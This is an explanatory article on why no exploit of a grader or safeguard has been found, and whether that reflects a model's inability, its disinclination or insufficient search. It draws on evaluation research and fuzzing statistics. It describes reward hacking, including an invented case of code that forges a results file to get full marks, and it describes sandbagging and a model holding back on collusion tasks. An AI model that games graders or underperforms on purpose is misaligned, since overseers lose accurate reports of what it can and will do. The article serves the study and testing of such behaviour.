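# Why an Exploit Was Never Found: Inability, Disinclination or Insufficient Search

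## The three readings and what each predicts

Developers of AI systems rely on automatic checks. A grader is a program that scores submitted work, such as code written by a language model. A safeguard, such as a content filter, blocks outputs that the developer does not want to reach users. A reward signal is a number that determines which behaviour training strengthens. Any of these can contain a loophole, a flaw that lets someone get a result the designer meant to prevent. An exploit is an input or course of action that uses the loophole. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by means the task's designer did not intend. Often nobody has seen an exploit, sometimes for years, and the people who depend on the check have to decide how much to trust it on that basis.

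In an invented example, a developer asks a language model to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. The grader runs 40 tests on the model's code, writes the outcomes to a file, then computes a score from the file. The submitted code runs in the same folder and has permission to write there. A program that writes "40 passed" to the file and ends the test run early would get full marks without converting any dates. In 1,000 attempts, no model has done this. The developer, who does not know about the loophole, sees 1,000 submissions that either convert the dates or fail in ordinary ways.

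One explanation is inability, meaning the model could not forge the file even if it tried. Perhaps it cannot work out how the grader collects its scores, or it can but fails to stop the test run at the right moment. Another is disinclination, meaning the model could forge the file but is disposed not to, perhaps because its training discouraged tampering. The third is insufficient search, meaning more effort or a different method would have found the exploit. For example, all 1,000 attempts may have used the same prompt, on a task so easy that hardly any of them touched the folder containing the file.

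These explanations can produce identical records. The web essay *thinking about propensity evaluations*, written in early 2024, repeats an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, usually refused requests for harmful content but provided it when given a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to get round refusals. A tester who only counted harmful answers to ordinary requests would have got a low number, just as they would have from a model that couldn't produce harmful content.

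It is also possible that no exploit exists. In its glossary, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if it passes every output that meets the goal. Only soundness matters for whether an exploit exists. A grader that rejects some correct date functions is incomplete, but rejecting them doesn't let incorrect ones pass.

Suppose the task is to find two factors of a large number, both greater than one, and the grader multiplies them and compares the product with the number. That rule is sound because only a real factorisation passes. By contrast, forty tests of a date function are unsound even without the writable file, since a program could store the 40 right answers and convert nothing else. The factoring grader is also only as sound as the program that does the multiplication, which could have a writable file of its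 own. Clean submissions can't establish soundness, however many there are, because a sound grader must reject every wrong output, including those nobody has submitted. A proof can establish soundness if the grader is small enough.

### Who is searching

A searcher is whatever could find the exploit, and the explanations above mean different things for different searchers.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many rollouts (complete attempts at a task), each rollout is scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a rollout gets full marks by forging the results file, training makes forgery more likely too. But training can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. If a model is disposed not to tamper, it doesn't produce the exploit for training to reinforce, so its disinclination looks like a failed search by the training process.

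Testing tools have no dispositions. If a fuzzer, which runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs, misses an exploit, either its generator cannot produce the right input or the search budget (the attempts, time, money and computing power available) ran out first. With human attackers, disinclination and insufficient search are hard to tell apart. Few people would spend a week breaking the grader of a date exercise, and a cash prize would increase both their willingness and the hours they worked.

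Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that "the model" can mean the bare trained network, the network with its system prompt and filters, the model in a loop with users, or the whole product. Each is a different system with different dispositions. They compare this to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together are hard to break. Similarly, if a filter strips every write command out of submitted code, the product cannot forge the results file, even though the network inside it may be both able and willing to. They raise a related problem with tests in which people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer system, with an AI system's help. The outcome depends more on the team's size, skill and motivation than on the AI system.

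Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. The first is to bound what a human adversary could get from the model. A developer judges whether such a test is adequate by comparing the testers' labour and skills with the adversaries'. The post's example is a red team (people hired to attack the system) of 100 full-time contractors, which outnumbers the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and probably has more skill per person. The second is to bound what the model itself might do when inputs in real use unlock dangerous behaviour. The post finds this much harder to assess, because there are no human adversaries to compare the testers with.

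### A three-factor model

A simple formula, this reference's own and not one from the literature, shows how different causes produce the same empty record:

expected exploits = opportunities × probability of trying × probability that a try succeeds

Three versions of the date example each give an expected count of 0.5, or an average of one exploit for every two repetitions of the whole exercise. In the first, a disinclined model gets 1,000 opportunities, tries on one in 1,000 of them, and succeeds in half its tries. In the second, an unable model also gets 1,000 opportunities and tries every time, but only one try in 2,000 succeeds. In the third, the grader has barely been searched and has faced only one attempt, by a willing model with an even chance of succeeding.

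| Case | Calculation | Expected exploits | If told to try every time | If a try succeeds half the time | With 1,000 times the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinclined | 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Unable | 1,000 × 1 × 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Barely searched | 1 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

If attempts are independent, the disinclined model and the unable model each leave a clean record about 61 per cent of the time, and the single attempt on the barely searched grader does so half the time. A clean record therefore cannot show which case applies. Telling the model to try can identify the disinclined model, because its expected number of exploits rises from 0.5 to 500 while the other two cases do not change. Extra skill changes the expected number only for the unable model.

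Making a thousand times as many attempts raises the expected number of exploits to 500 in all three cases, so that total alone doesn't distinguish them. They differ in how many attempts it takes to get there. The barely searched grader should yield 500 exploits in its first 1,000 attempts, while the disinclined and unable models have already made that many with almost no success and would need a million.

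The line between inability and insufficient search also depends on how much search is allowed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models acquire reasoning, sorts tasks by a model's probability of success. A task is in the "null set" if that probability is negligible, and "feasible" if it is far enough above zero for the model to solve the task reliably with finite compute. Tasks in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning, and its results on them are erratic. A model that succeeds once in 2,000 attempts on average will probably fail if it gets 100 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed if it gets a million. *From Grind to Grasp* counts something as a capability only if a system can achieve it within a given amount of work. So "the model could not" means that it could not within that amount of work, unless the probability of success is exactly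 zero. If no exploit exists, the probability is zero for every searcher, and different instructions, more skill or more attempts will not change the result.

The formula has two weak points. The first is that its factors interact, because a system cannot decline an exploit it has not noticed. The disinclined model's one-in-1,000 rate of trying could mean that it notices the writable file every time and exploits it once. It could just as well mean that the model notices the file once in 1,000 attempts and exploits it whenever it does, in which case "disinclined" is the wrong label. Telling a model to "use any flaw you come across" should make it exploit the file far more often if it had been noticing the file and abstaining. A model that rarely notices the file needs to be told to "look for a flaw in the grader", or even where to look. If an experimenter puts all of these instructions in one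 prompt and the model succeeds, the result shows that the model can carry out the exploit, but not whether it had previously missed the flaw or declined to use it.

Attempts may also not be independent. An average success rate of one in 2,000 might mean that every attempt has that chance, or that one prompt in 2,000 leads the model straight to the exploit and the rest never do. In the second case, a million more attempts with an unlucky prompt would find nothing, and the column of 500s in the table would be wrong. Redwood Research gives a related warning about small samples. A developer might have ten dangerous tasks, train the model to do its best on five, and test it on the other five. If one of the test tasks is collusion with other models and the model does badly on it, the developer cannot conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it may be holding back only on collusion.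 With unlimited tasks, a random split would have put some collusion tasks in the training half, but with ten it might not.

### Whether capability and propensity come apart

The formula treats willingness and skill as separate quantities, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can measure them separately. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability" as shorthand for what a system can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do. In the slightly tighter definitions used here, capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task and it tries, and propensity is how often it does something when it has the opportunity and nobody tells it to. The two are hard to measure separately because testers observe only what a system did.

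In an old philosophical account, a person has an ability when they would succeed if they tried. A version for language models is that a model has a capability if, under some choice of prompt and settings, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is directed at the task. A tester can check whether an output is directed at the task without looking inside the model, by changing the input. If a piece of submitted code is an attempt to forge the results file, then renaming the file should change the code, and rewording the request for a date function should not. The tester keeps only the outputs that pass this check and counts the successes among them.

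This works well enough for a model that tries often. The disinclined model tries in about one of every 1,000 outputs, so discarding the rest of a 1,000-output sample leaves roughly one, which is too few for a reliable estimate. If training were so thorough that no prompt could get the model to tamper, it might still be true that the model would forge the file if it tried, yet it seems wrong to credit it with a capability that nothing can bring out. Philosophers give the example of a man with a phobia of red sweets, who would succeed if he reached for one but cannot reach for one. Both inability and disinclination describe him. A developer wants to know whether something easy, such as a clever prompt or a little further training, would get a model to try again.

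The Redwood Research post says of skills and propensities, "I don't know how to precisely distinguish these". It instead offers a practical definition of a capability as a number that upper-bounds the score particular models will get on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To get this number, the developer picks the measure, builds a similar but safer task, pushes a model to do as well on it as possible, and extrapolates. For the date grader, the measure might be forged results per 1,000 attempts, and the safer task might be an exercise with a loophole that the experimenters planted so that they know an exploit exists. The developer doesn't need to know whether the real model would be unwilling, because the bound is calculated as if it were willing.

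That is a sensible way to make a safety decision, but it does not explain why the exploit went unfound, and it depends heavily on how hard testers pushed the model. The post itself notes that a model may fall short of its best because it underperforms strategically to look safe (sandbagging), has a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, or imitates what a human would do where some inhuman strategy would work better. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results the opposite way, as lower bounds, because real settings may allow much higher performance than a controlled test, as well as approaches the evaluators never thought of. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what a model can achieve. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods,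 people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

The two camps are closer than the labels "upper bound" and "lower bound" suggest. A raw score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Treating it as an upper bound as well requires arguing that the elicitation brought out the model's full capability, and the uncertainty lies in that argument.

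A third camp wants to measure both capabilities and propensities properly. Voudouris and colleagues treat both as dispositions, properties like fragility that concern what would happen under conditions that may never arise. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously treats dispositions as related to abilities but nominally distinct from them.) Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the two by which features of the situation make the behaviour more or less likely. For capabilities these are the demands of the task, and for propensities they are its incentives, such as whether the prompt presents the behaviour as justified or whether there are signs that someone is watching.

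This can be tested directly on the date grader. The first part of the experiment would hold the incentives fixed and make forgery harder step by step, with a hidden file or a checksum, to find where it stops succeeding. The second would hold the difficulty of forgery fixed and change the reasons to forge, with an honest task that is nearly impossible or a prompt that permits shortcuts, to see whether the number of tries changes. A single red-team exercise does neither. In their view, it samples a tiny, adversarially chosen set of the possible situations and reports the worst thing found there.

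Voudouris and colleagues call the two families conceptually independent, but acknowledge that there is no mature theory yet of which features of a situation matter for AI systems. In practice the features overlap. A comment in the task folder saying that the results file is writable makes the exploit easier and also suggests it. Existing tests of propensity also partly measure capability. *thinking about propensity evaluations* points out that if a model gains knowledge but stays equally honest, more of its answers will be true, and a test that scores true answers will wrongly show an improvement in honesty. The essay suggests treating performance on many such tests as the product of a capability term and a non-capability term, much like the last two factors of the formula above.

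The most developed attempt to put numbers on this is Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from a standard model in educational testing, which gives the probability that a test-taker gets an item right as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success falls off, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt. Offered a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500, a reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a very timid one takes the $10, and both miss the best average return. So they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, which leaves an "ideal band" between them. Move the upper limit off to infinity and the ordinary ability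 model comes back, which makes capability a special case of the same mathematics.

They then used system prompts to push twelve language models towards and away from four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. They chose easy questions so that skill would not affect the results. In most combinations of model and tendency, the measured propensity closely followed the prompting. Adding propensities to a predictor of which questions a model would get right slightly improved it. They measured the improvement in AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is random guessing. The gain was usually 0.02 or 0.03 on questions where overconfidence should matter. On six ordinary benchmarks, it was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not trained on.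 When it had trained on the benchmark, the gain was 0.0015, which was not statistically significant.

Inability and disinclination can therefore be separated for multiple-choice questions that everybody can answer. An agent working in a folder with a writable results file is a very different case, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leave agents and long tasks to future work, where they expect propensities to matter more. Even in their own tests, Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, stayed cautious about answering beyond its knowledge when the prompt pushed it the other way. They suggest that it either lacked the capability to follow the prompt or genuinely resisted it, which leaves open the question their method was meant to settle. There is also no ready-made scale for exploiting loopholes, which is not among the 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, in the October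 2026 battery by Romero and colleagues.

Despite the dispute, someone responsible for a grader can rule out inability without a theory of trying if the model forges the file when asked. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or may be holding back. Telling these apart takes something stronger than a request, such as training the model on the task.

### Predictions

The table below shows what each reading predicts when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Outside experiments, several factors usually change together. A new model is usually both more skilled and trained differently against misconduct, and wider deployment brings new users and tasks as well as more use. The table also assumes that someone checks each reported exploit, because a model instructed or rewarded to find flaws may report ones that don't exist.

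A single confirmed exploit shows that the grader can be exploited. There is no equally quick way to show that no exploit exists, because a searcher that is completely unable to find exploits will keep failing indefinitely whether or not the grader is sound. Only a different searcher or a proof can distinguish these cases.

| Change | Inability | Disinclination | Insufficient search | No exploit exists |
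|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the system to look | Tries appear and fail | Exploits appear quickly, if the system complies | Little change, unless the request points somewhere new | Nothing, or claims that fail on checking |
| Train it to look | Slow or no progress until training supplies the missing skill | Exploits appear after little training | Exploits appear as training adds attempts and variety | Nothing, or more false claims |
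| Add attempts, same method | Nothing, or a trickle if each attempt has a tiny independent chance | Rare exploits, roughly in proportion to attempts | Exploits appear soon, unless every attempt shares a blind spot | Nothing |
| Change the search method | Success if the new method or tool supplies what was missing | Little change, unless the method gets round the disposition | Exploits appear where the old method never looked | Nothing |
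| Use a stronger model | Exploits appear once skill passes the required level | No change from skill alone; the new model's dispositions decide | The same exploit turns up in fewer attempts | Nothing |
| Widen deployment | Nothing from the model alone; skilled users may supply the missing step | Occasional exploits, where unusual prompts or incentives tip the balance | Exploits appear as volume and variety grow | Nothing, as long as the grader and its goal stay the same |

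## What a failed search can show

### The rule of three

A search that finds nothing still limits how often that kind of search can succeed. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of finding an exploit, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a long run of failures very unlikely, so a tester can look for the value of p at which the run had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

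(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent attempts without a success, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

The limit for 10,000 clean attempts is 3 in 10,000, or about one in 3,300. The 1,000 clean submissions in the date example give a higher limit of 3 in 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean attempts. A tester who wants 99 per cent confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

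Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were 3 in 10,000 or higher, 10,000 attempts would all fail at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That probability also depends on how plausible the tester found each possible rate before the test.

The rule puts a bound only on the overall rate of exploits per attempt, so it doesn't distinguish the disinclined model in the three-factor example from the unable one.

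The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 prompts, each run 100 times, and the prompt alone decides whether the model exploits the grader. The tester then has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3 per cent of prompts, a hundred times higher than the 0.03 per cent that 10,000 independent trials would give.

### Counting behaviours seen once

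The rule of three uses only the number of failed attempts. Software testers usually know more, because a fuzzer can record how the program behaved on each input. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to this record.

An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest will catch some species thousands of times and others only once, and will miss many altogether. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and the program's behaviour on it as the species. In his main example, a behaviour is the path that the input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. The number of behaviours seen exactly once indicates how many are still unseen:

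chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ behaviours seen exactly once ÷ inputs so far

If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 20 behaviours have appeared exactly once, the estimate is 20 ÷ 10,000,000, or 2 in a million.

This works because, if the inputs are independent, each of the 10 million was equally likely to have come last. The last input would have shown something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour, which is true of just 20 inputs. The chance that one of those 20 came last is 2 in a million, and this is also a fair estimate of the chance that the next input will show something new. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimator.

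The same figure, 2 in a million, is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability. Böhme counts a crash as a separate behaviour, even when another input took the same path without crashing, so if no input has crashed the program so far, the first crash will be new behaviour. A new vulnerability therefore cannot be more likely than new behaviour of any kind. Most new behaviour is harmless, so the chance of a vulnerability is probably well below the limit.

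For a fuzzer with independent inputs, the rule of three gives an even lower limit, 0.3 in a million after 10 million inputs without a crash. The count of one-off behaviours adds a measure of how often the search is still finding something new. Another run of 10 million inputs without a crash might have 20,000 one-off behaviours instead of 20. The rule of three would give the same limit for both runs, but in the run with 20,000, about one input in 500 is still producing a new behaviour.

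That difference matters because many fuzzers adapt. They keep inputs that reached new code and alter them to make more, so a new path can make a later crash more likely. The rule of three assumes this chance never changes. Adaptation also breaks the independence behind Böhme's estimate, so he tested his estimators on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The errors were fairly small and shrank as the runs got longer.

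One of his examples is a week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers. The run used the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) and a tool that makes the program crash when it misuses memory. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had been taken by exactly one input, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

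AFL's own display was much less informative. It showed the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. A tester relying on it would have thought that the search was running out of new paths at 12 hours and finding them quickly again at 24. Böhme's method estimated the wait for the next new path at a minute and a half at the 12-hour mark and 15 minutes at the 24-hour mark.

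He also estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach, using the number seen once (f₁) and the number seen exactly twice (f₂):

estimated total = paths found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

These estimated totals are less reliable. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 70 seen twice, and the formula gives a total of about 6,370. At 24 hours it gives about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was almost a thousand higher than this final estimate, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths AFL eventually found.

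Testers often decide when to stop without any of these figures. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzer is used in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The company told him that the decision was based mostly on experience.

When a flaw can vary in severity, a tester may care more about the worst case than about new kinds of behaviour. Differential fuzzing compares the resources used by different runs of a program. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the largest differences seen so far to estimate how large the maximum could be. Forecasts of rare behaviour in language models also use extreme value theory.

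### Why each further bug costs more

A tester who has found nothing may wonder whether more searching would help. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this by running two adaptive fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time.

Most of the programs (263) came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. Böhme and Falk left out programs that crashed or stopped yielding new behaviour within minutes. They also deleted the example inputs that projects supply to get a fuzzer started, because with those inputs the fuzzer often stopped finding new behaviour almost immediately. Another 25 programs came from a Google test suite whose programs each have at least one known vulnerability. Böhme and Falk ran LibFuzzer for six hours per run, 4 times on each OSS-Fuzz program and 20 times on each program in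 the test suite. They ran AFL for longer on six other programs.

The study measured search effort in machines, but it calculated the effect of adding machines instead of running hundreds of them on one program. It noted when each discovery happened and divided the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Real machines would do worse than this, because the calculation assumes that twice as many machines generate inputs twice as fast and share every discovery instantly.

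The estimate for 512 machines assumes that known bugs turn up faster in proportion to the number of machines. It divides every search time by 512, which cuts the average time to find the same vulnerabilities in the test suite from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. This assumption is reasonable for a fuzzer that picks its inputs independently.

The result for new bugs is more informative because it depends on when discoveries actually happened. Each doubling of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries. In the test suite, a straight line relating extra vulnerabilities to the number of doublings accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation. Böhme and Falk illustrate this by supposing that each further bug found in 24 hours might need twice as many machines. Ten further bugs would then need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many, so a tester with 25 machines would need 25,600.

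The evidence is stronger for code coverage than for vulnerabilities, because the researchers could count vulnerabilities only in the 25 programs in the test suite. The computing power needed sometimes rose even faster. On the network analyser Wireshark, for example, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did.

The pattern follows if some bugs are many times harder to hit than others, as they were in the test suite. LibFuzzer found the vulnerability in one program, c-ares, within 20 seconds in all 20 runs. It never found the vulnerabilities in harfbuzz and lcms, even with the equivalent of 1,024 machines running for 20 seconds. The table below is an invented example with five bugs, each ten times harder to hit than the one above it. One machine can try a million inputs in the time available. The percentages are the chance of finding each bug at least once, from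 the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single input hits the bug and n is the number of inputs tried.

| Chance of hitting the bug per input | 1 machine | 10 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% | 63% |
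| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average number of bugs found | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

At any budget, the search almost certainly finds the easy bugs and almost certainly misses the hard ones, with only one or two in doubt. Each bug is ten times as hard to hit as the one before, so using ten times the machines adds one bug on average. If each were only twice as hard, doubling the machines would add one.

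Böhme and Falk got the same pattern by simulating 1,000 behaviours whose probabilities varied this widely. The pattern disappears if only one bug remains or if all bugs are equally hard to hit. With 1,000 bugs that each have a one-in-a-million chance per input, a million inputs would find about 630, and ten million would find practically all.

This makes insufficient search harder to recognise, because a bit more effort may find nothing even when a grader has barely been searched. In the table's example, a second run of a million inputs has about a seven in ten chance of finding nothing new, even though more than three of the five bugs remain undiscovered on average. A tester who doubles the number of inputs and still finds nothing has learned very little about whether hard exploits exist.

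### What the search method leaves out

Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what they made of these results. Several replied that a better fuzzer would help more than extra machines. One, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that a bug has no fixed difficulty. A fuzzer given the grammar of the files a program reads can reach more of the program's code with a fraction of the computing power. In the table, a better fuzzer would change the left-hand column.

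A fuzzer less suited to the flaw has the opposite effect. Suppose a program unlocks a hidden function whenever an input begins with one particular eight-byte value. If a fuzzer picks bytes at random, each input has one chance in 2⁶⁴ of hitting that value, or about one in 18 billion billion. When Böhme wrote, OSS-Fuzz was generating around 10 trillion inputs a day across all its projects. Even at that speed, the average wait would be about 5,000 years. An attacker who can read the source code could copy the value out of it in a minute. The estimate that the fuzzer's next input almost certainly won't unlock the function is correct, but it doesn't apply to the attacker.

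Every statistical limit in this section applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those already tried. Böhme illustrates this restriction with a flaw in an Android app that appears only when the battery is low. If a fuzzer cannot generate low-battery events, the flaw is outside its search space, and no number of clean runs is evidence that the flaw is absent. He claims only that the estimate applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer.

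A fuzzer can also trigger a flaw without anyone noticing. The memory-checking tool in the libjpeg-turbo run catches programs that read or write outside their allotted memory, but not a user who gains an administrator's rights. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes a flaw that no crash detector would catch. In 2018, Google released Markup, an Android tool that let people crop images. Researchers found in 2023 that it only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file. Someone who cropped a credit card number out of a picture could still have sent the number. The tool didn't crash, and it would have passed every test of whether the picture looked cropped.

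Enough further inputs will find an exploit if the search was merely insufficient, but extra machines will not help if the fuzzer cannot generate it. The number of behaviours seen only once helps a tester judge which is more likely. While many behaviours have appeared only once, the search is unfinished, and running the same fuzzer for longer may well find something. When hardly any have, the fuzzer has found nearly everything it can reach. By the end of Böhme's week-long run on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had found an estimated 99.7 per cent of the paths open to it but no memory error. The run could not show whether the library had no memory error that this set-up could detect or whether finding one needed a different method.

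Searches can also seem to level off and then pick up again. Ten minutes into one libjpeg-turbo run, the fuzzer, AFL, had covered 70.5 per cent of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes. It reached 83.3 per cent because AFL had adapted. Coverage also suddenly began to grow faster partway through Böhme and Falk's three-month run on another library, libxml2.

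For a language model, the prompt is part of the search method. The 1,000 submissions in the date example came from a model that was asked to write a date function, so the limit of 3 in 1,000 applies to further requests of that kind. If the developer asks the model to look for a flaw in the grader instead, the model's outputs will come from a different distribution, and the limit will not apply to them.

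### Counting the vulnerabilities that remain

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and discovers no vulnerabilities. He says fuzzing provides "little to no empirical evidence" about how many remain.

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, looks like a promising way to estimate how many vulnerabilities a piece of software contains. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch 100, mark them and put them back. If a second catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish, then about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, and the lake holds about 500. For software, two teams of testers would replace the two catches. If each team finds ten vulnerabilities and five are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20.

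Spring gives two reasons why this does not work for fuzzing. The first is that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. One test is whether a single fix would stop both, but programmers can disagree about what counts as a single fix. If the teams recognised only two of their five shared finds as matches, the estimate would rise from 20 to 50.

The second is that the method requires the two catches to be independent, and Spring argues that program outputs are not. Two teams with similar fuzzers will tend to hit the same easy bugs. If each team finds ten bugs and nine are the same, the formula gives a total of about 11, even if a different tool would find a hundred harder ones. If neither team has found an exploit, the formula becomes 0 × 0 ÷ 0, so capture-recapture gives no estimate of how many exist.

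Böhme's two 2018 papers came out before Spring's but already address part of the objection. AFL labels paths automatically, so nobody has to judge whether two crashes are the same vulnerability. The labels still depend on a choice, because AFL groups similar paths together and a coarser grouping leaves fewer behaviours seen only once. If a tester recorded only "crash" or "no crash", a clean run would have no behaviours seen only once, and the estimated chance of something new would be zero, which is too optimistic.

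Böhme's position is weaker on independence. His formula for the total number of paths comes from work by the statistician Anne Chao, including a 1987 paper on capture-recapture when some animals are harder to catch than others. It therefore allows for some behaviours being much rarer than others, but it doesn't correct for a fuzzer that chooses its inputs based on earlier ones. Böhme acknowledges that this bias needs correcting and lists it as a problem for future research. His tests on six programs suggest that the bias is tolerable for AFL, but they don't rule out a larger bias elsewhere.

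The computer scientist John Rushby made an earlier version of this objection in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, so similar loads have similar effects. Software can work on one input and fail on a similar one, so Rushby saw little justification for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones. Böhme replies that the ecological methods do not assume continuity. They estimate how much of the fuzzer's future output will fall into classes it hasn't produced yet, and that estimate doesn't depend on whether similar inputs behave alike.

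But Spring asks how many vulnerabilities remain, while Böhme estimates how likely one fuzzer is to hit one on its next input. If a program had 1,000 vulnerabilities, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being hit by any given input, the chance that the next input hits one of them would be only one in a billion. Böhme's low figure and Spring's pessimism would then both be right. If Spring means "little to no empirical evidence" to cover the chance of finding a vulnerability by the same method, he goes too far, because a long run that finds nothing does put a limit on that chance. He is right about the number of vulnerabilities and about the chance of finding one by other methods.

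Spring also argues from theory that there is always another vulnerability. He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A procedure for listing every vulnerable state of every program would solve Turing's problem, Spring argues, so it cannot exist. He adds that real computers, though finite, have far too many possible states to check one by one. This is a good reason not to expect a complete list of vulnerabilities for a large program, but it does not show that every program has a flaw. Spring accepts that verification tools can establish specific properties of specific programs, and the factoring grader may be simple enough to check completely.

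### Claims that observation cannot settle

Herley (2016) argues more generally, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, that observing a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed in the future.

One exploit would prove the opposite claim, that somebody will eventually exploit this grader, but no period without an exploit can refute it, because the claim has no deadline. Herley says he used a six-character lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Somebody who had predicted that an attacker would guess the password could still say that one eventually would.

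Herley is mainly concerned with claims that a precaution is necessary. To refute "you are not secure unless you change your password regularly", a critic would have to find someone who is secure without doing so, but nobody can observe that a person is secure. Precautions therefore pile up, because a new attack can always justify adding one and nothing anyone observes can justify dropping one. Herley could find no organisation that supported its password rules with testable claims or evidence of better outcomes.

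The insufficient-search reading has the same weakness when stated loosely. "A cleverer attacker would have found an exploit" is compatible with any clean record, even that of a grader with no loopholes. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a lack of difference would count against the claim. "This fuzzer will crash the program within the next 10 million inputs" specifies a method and a budget, so it can turn out to be wrong. The rule of three and Böhme's estimate can give numbers because they apply to claims limited in this way.

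Such claims can still require a lot of data to test. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a precaution prevents it would probably take millions of users and several years. By the rule of three, even showing that the attack rate is below one in a million per year would take three million user-years without an incident.

A proof can rule out exploits without a search, but only if its assumptions about what attackers cannot do are correct. Böhme gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and showed that the code kept information confidential under a given security policy. Four years later, Spectre appeared, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes, and the proof had not covered timing. A proof that a small grader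 is sound likewise covers only what its authors modelled.

Böhme concludes that people should assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws, and that every search method will miss some of them. He compares search tools to fishing nets that can be mended whenever someone discovers a fish that slipped through. He recommends fixing the tool as well as the program when someone finds a flaw the tool missed. A tester who has never found anything has no missed flaw to learn from, but can plant a flaw and check whether the search finds it.

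## Experiments that ask models to find planted loopholes

Experimenters who plant a loophole know that an exploit exists. They can then run the same tasks with two prompts, one that only sets the task and one that also asks the model to look for flaws in the grader. A much higher exploit rate with the second prompt suggests disinclination, and failure with both prompts suggests inability.

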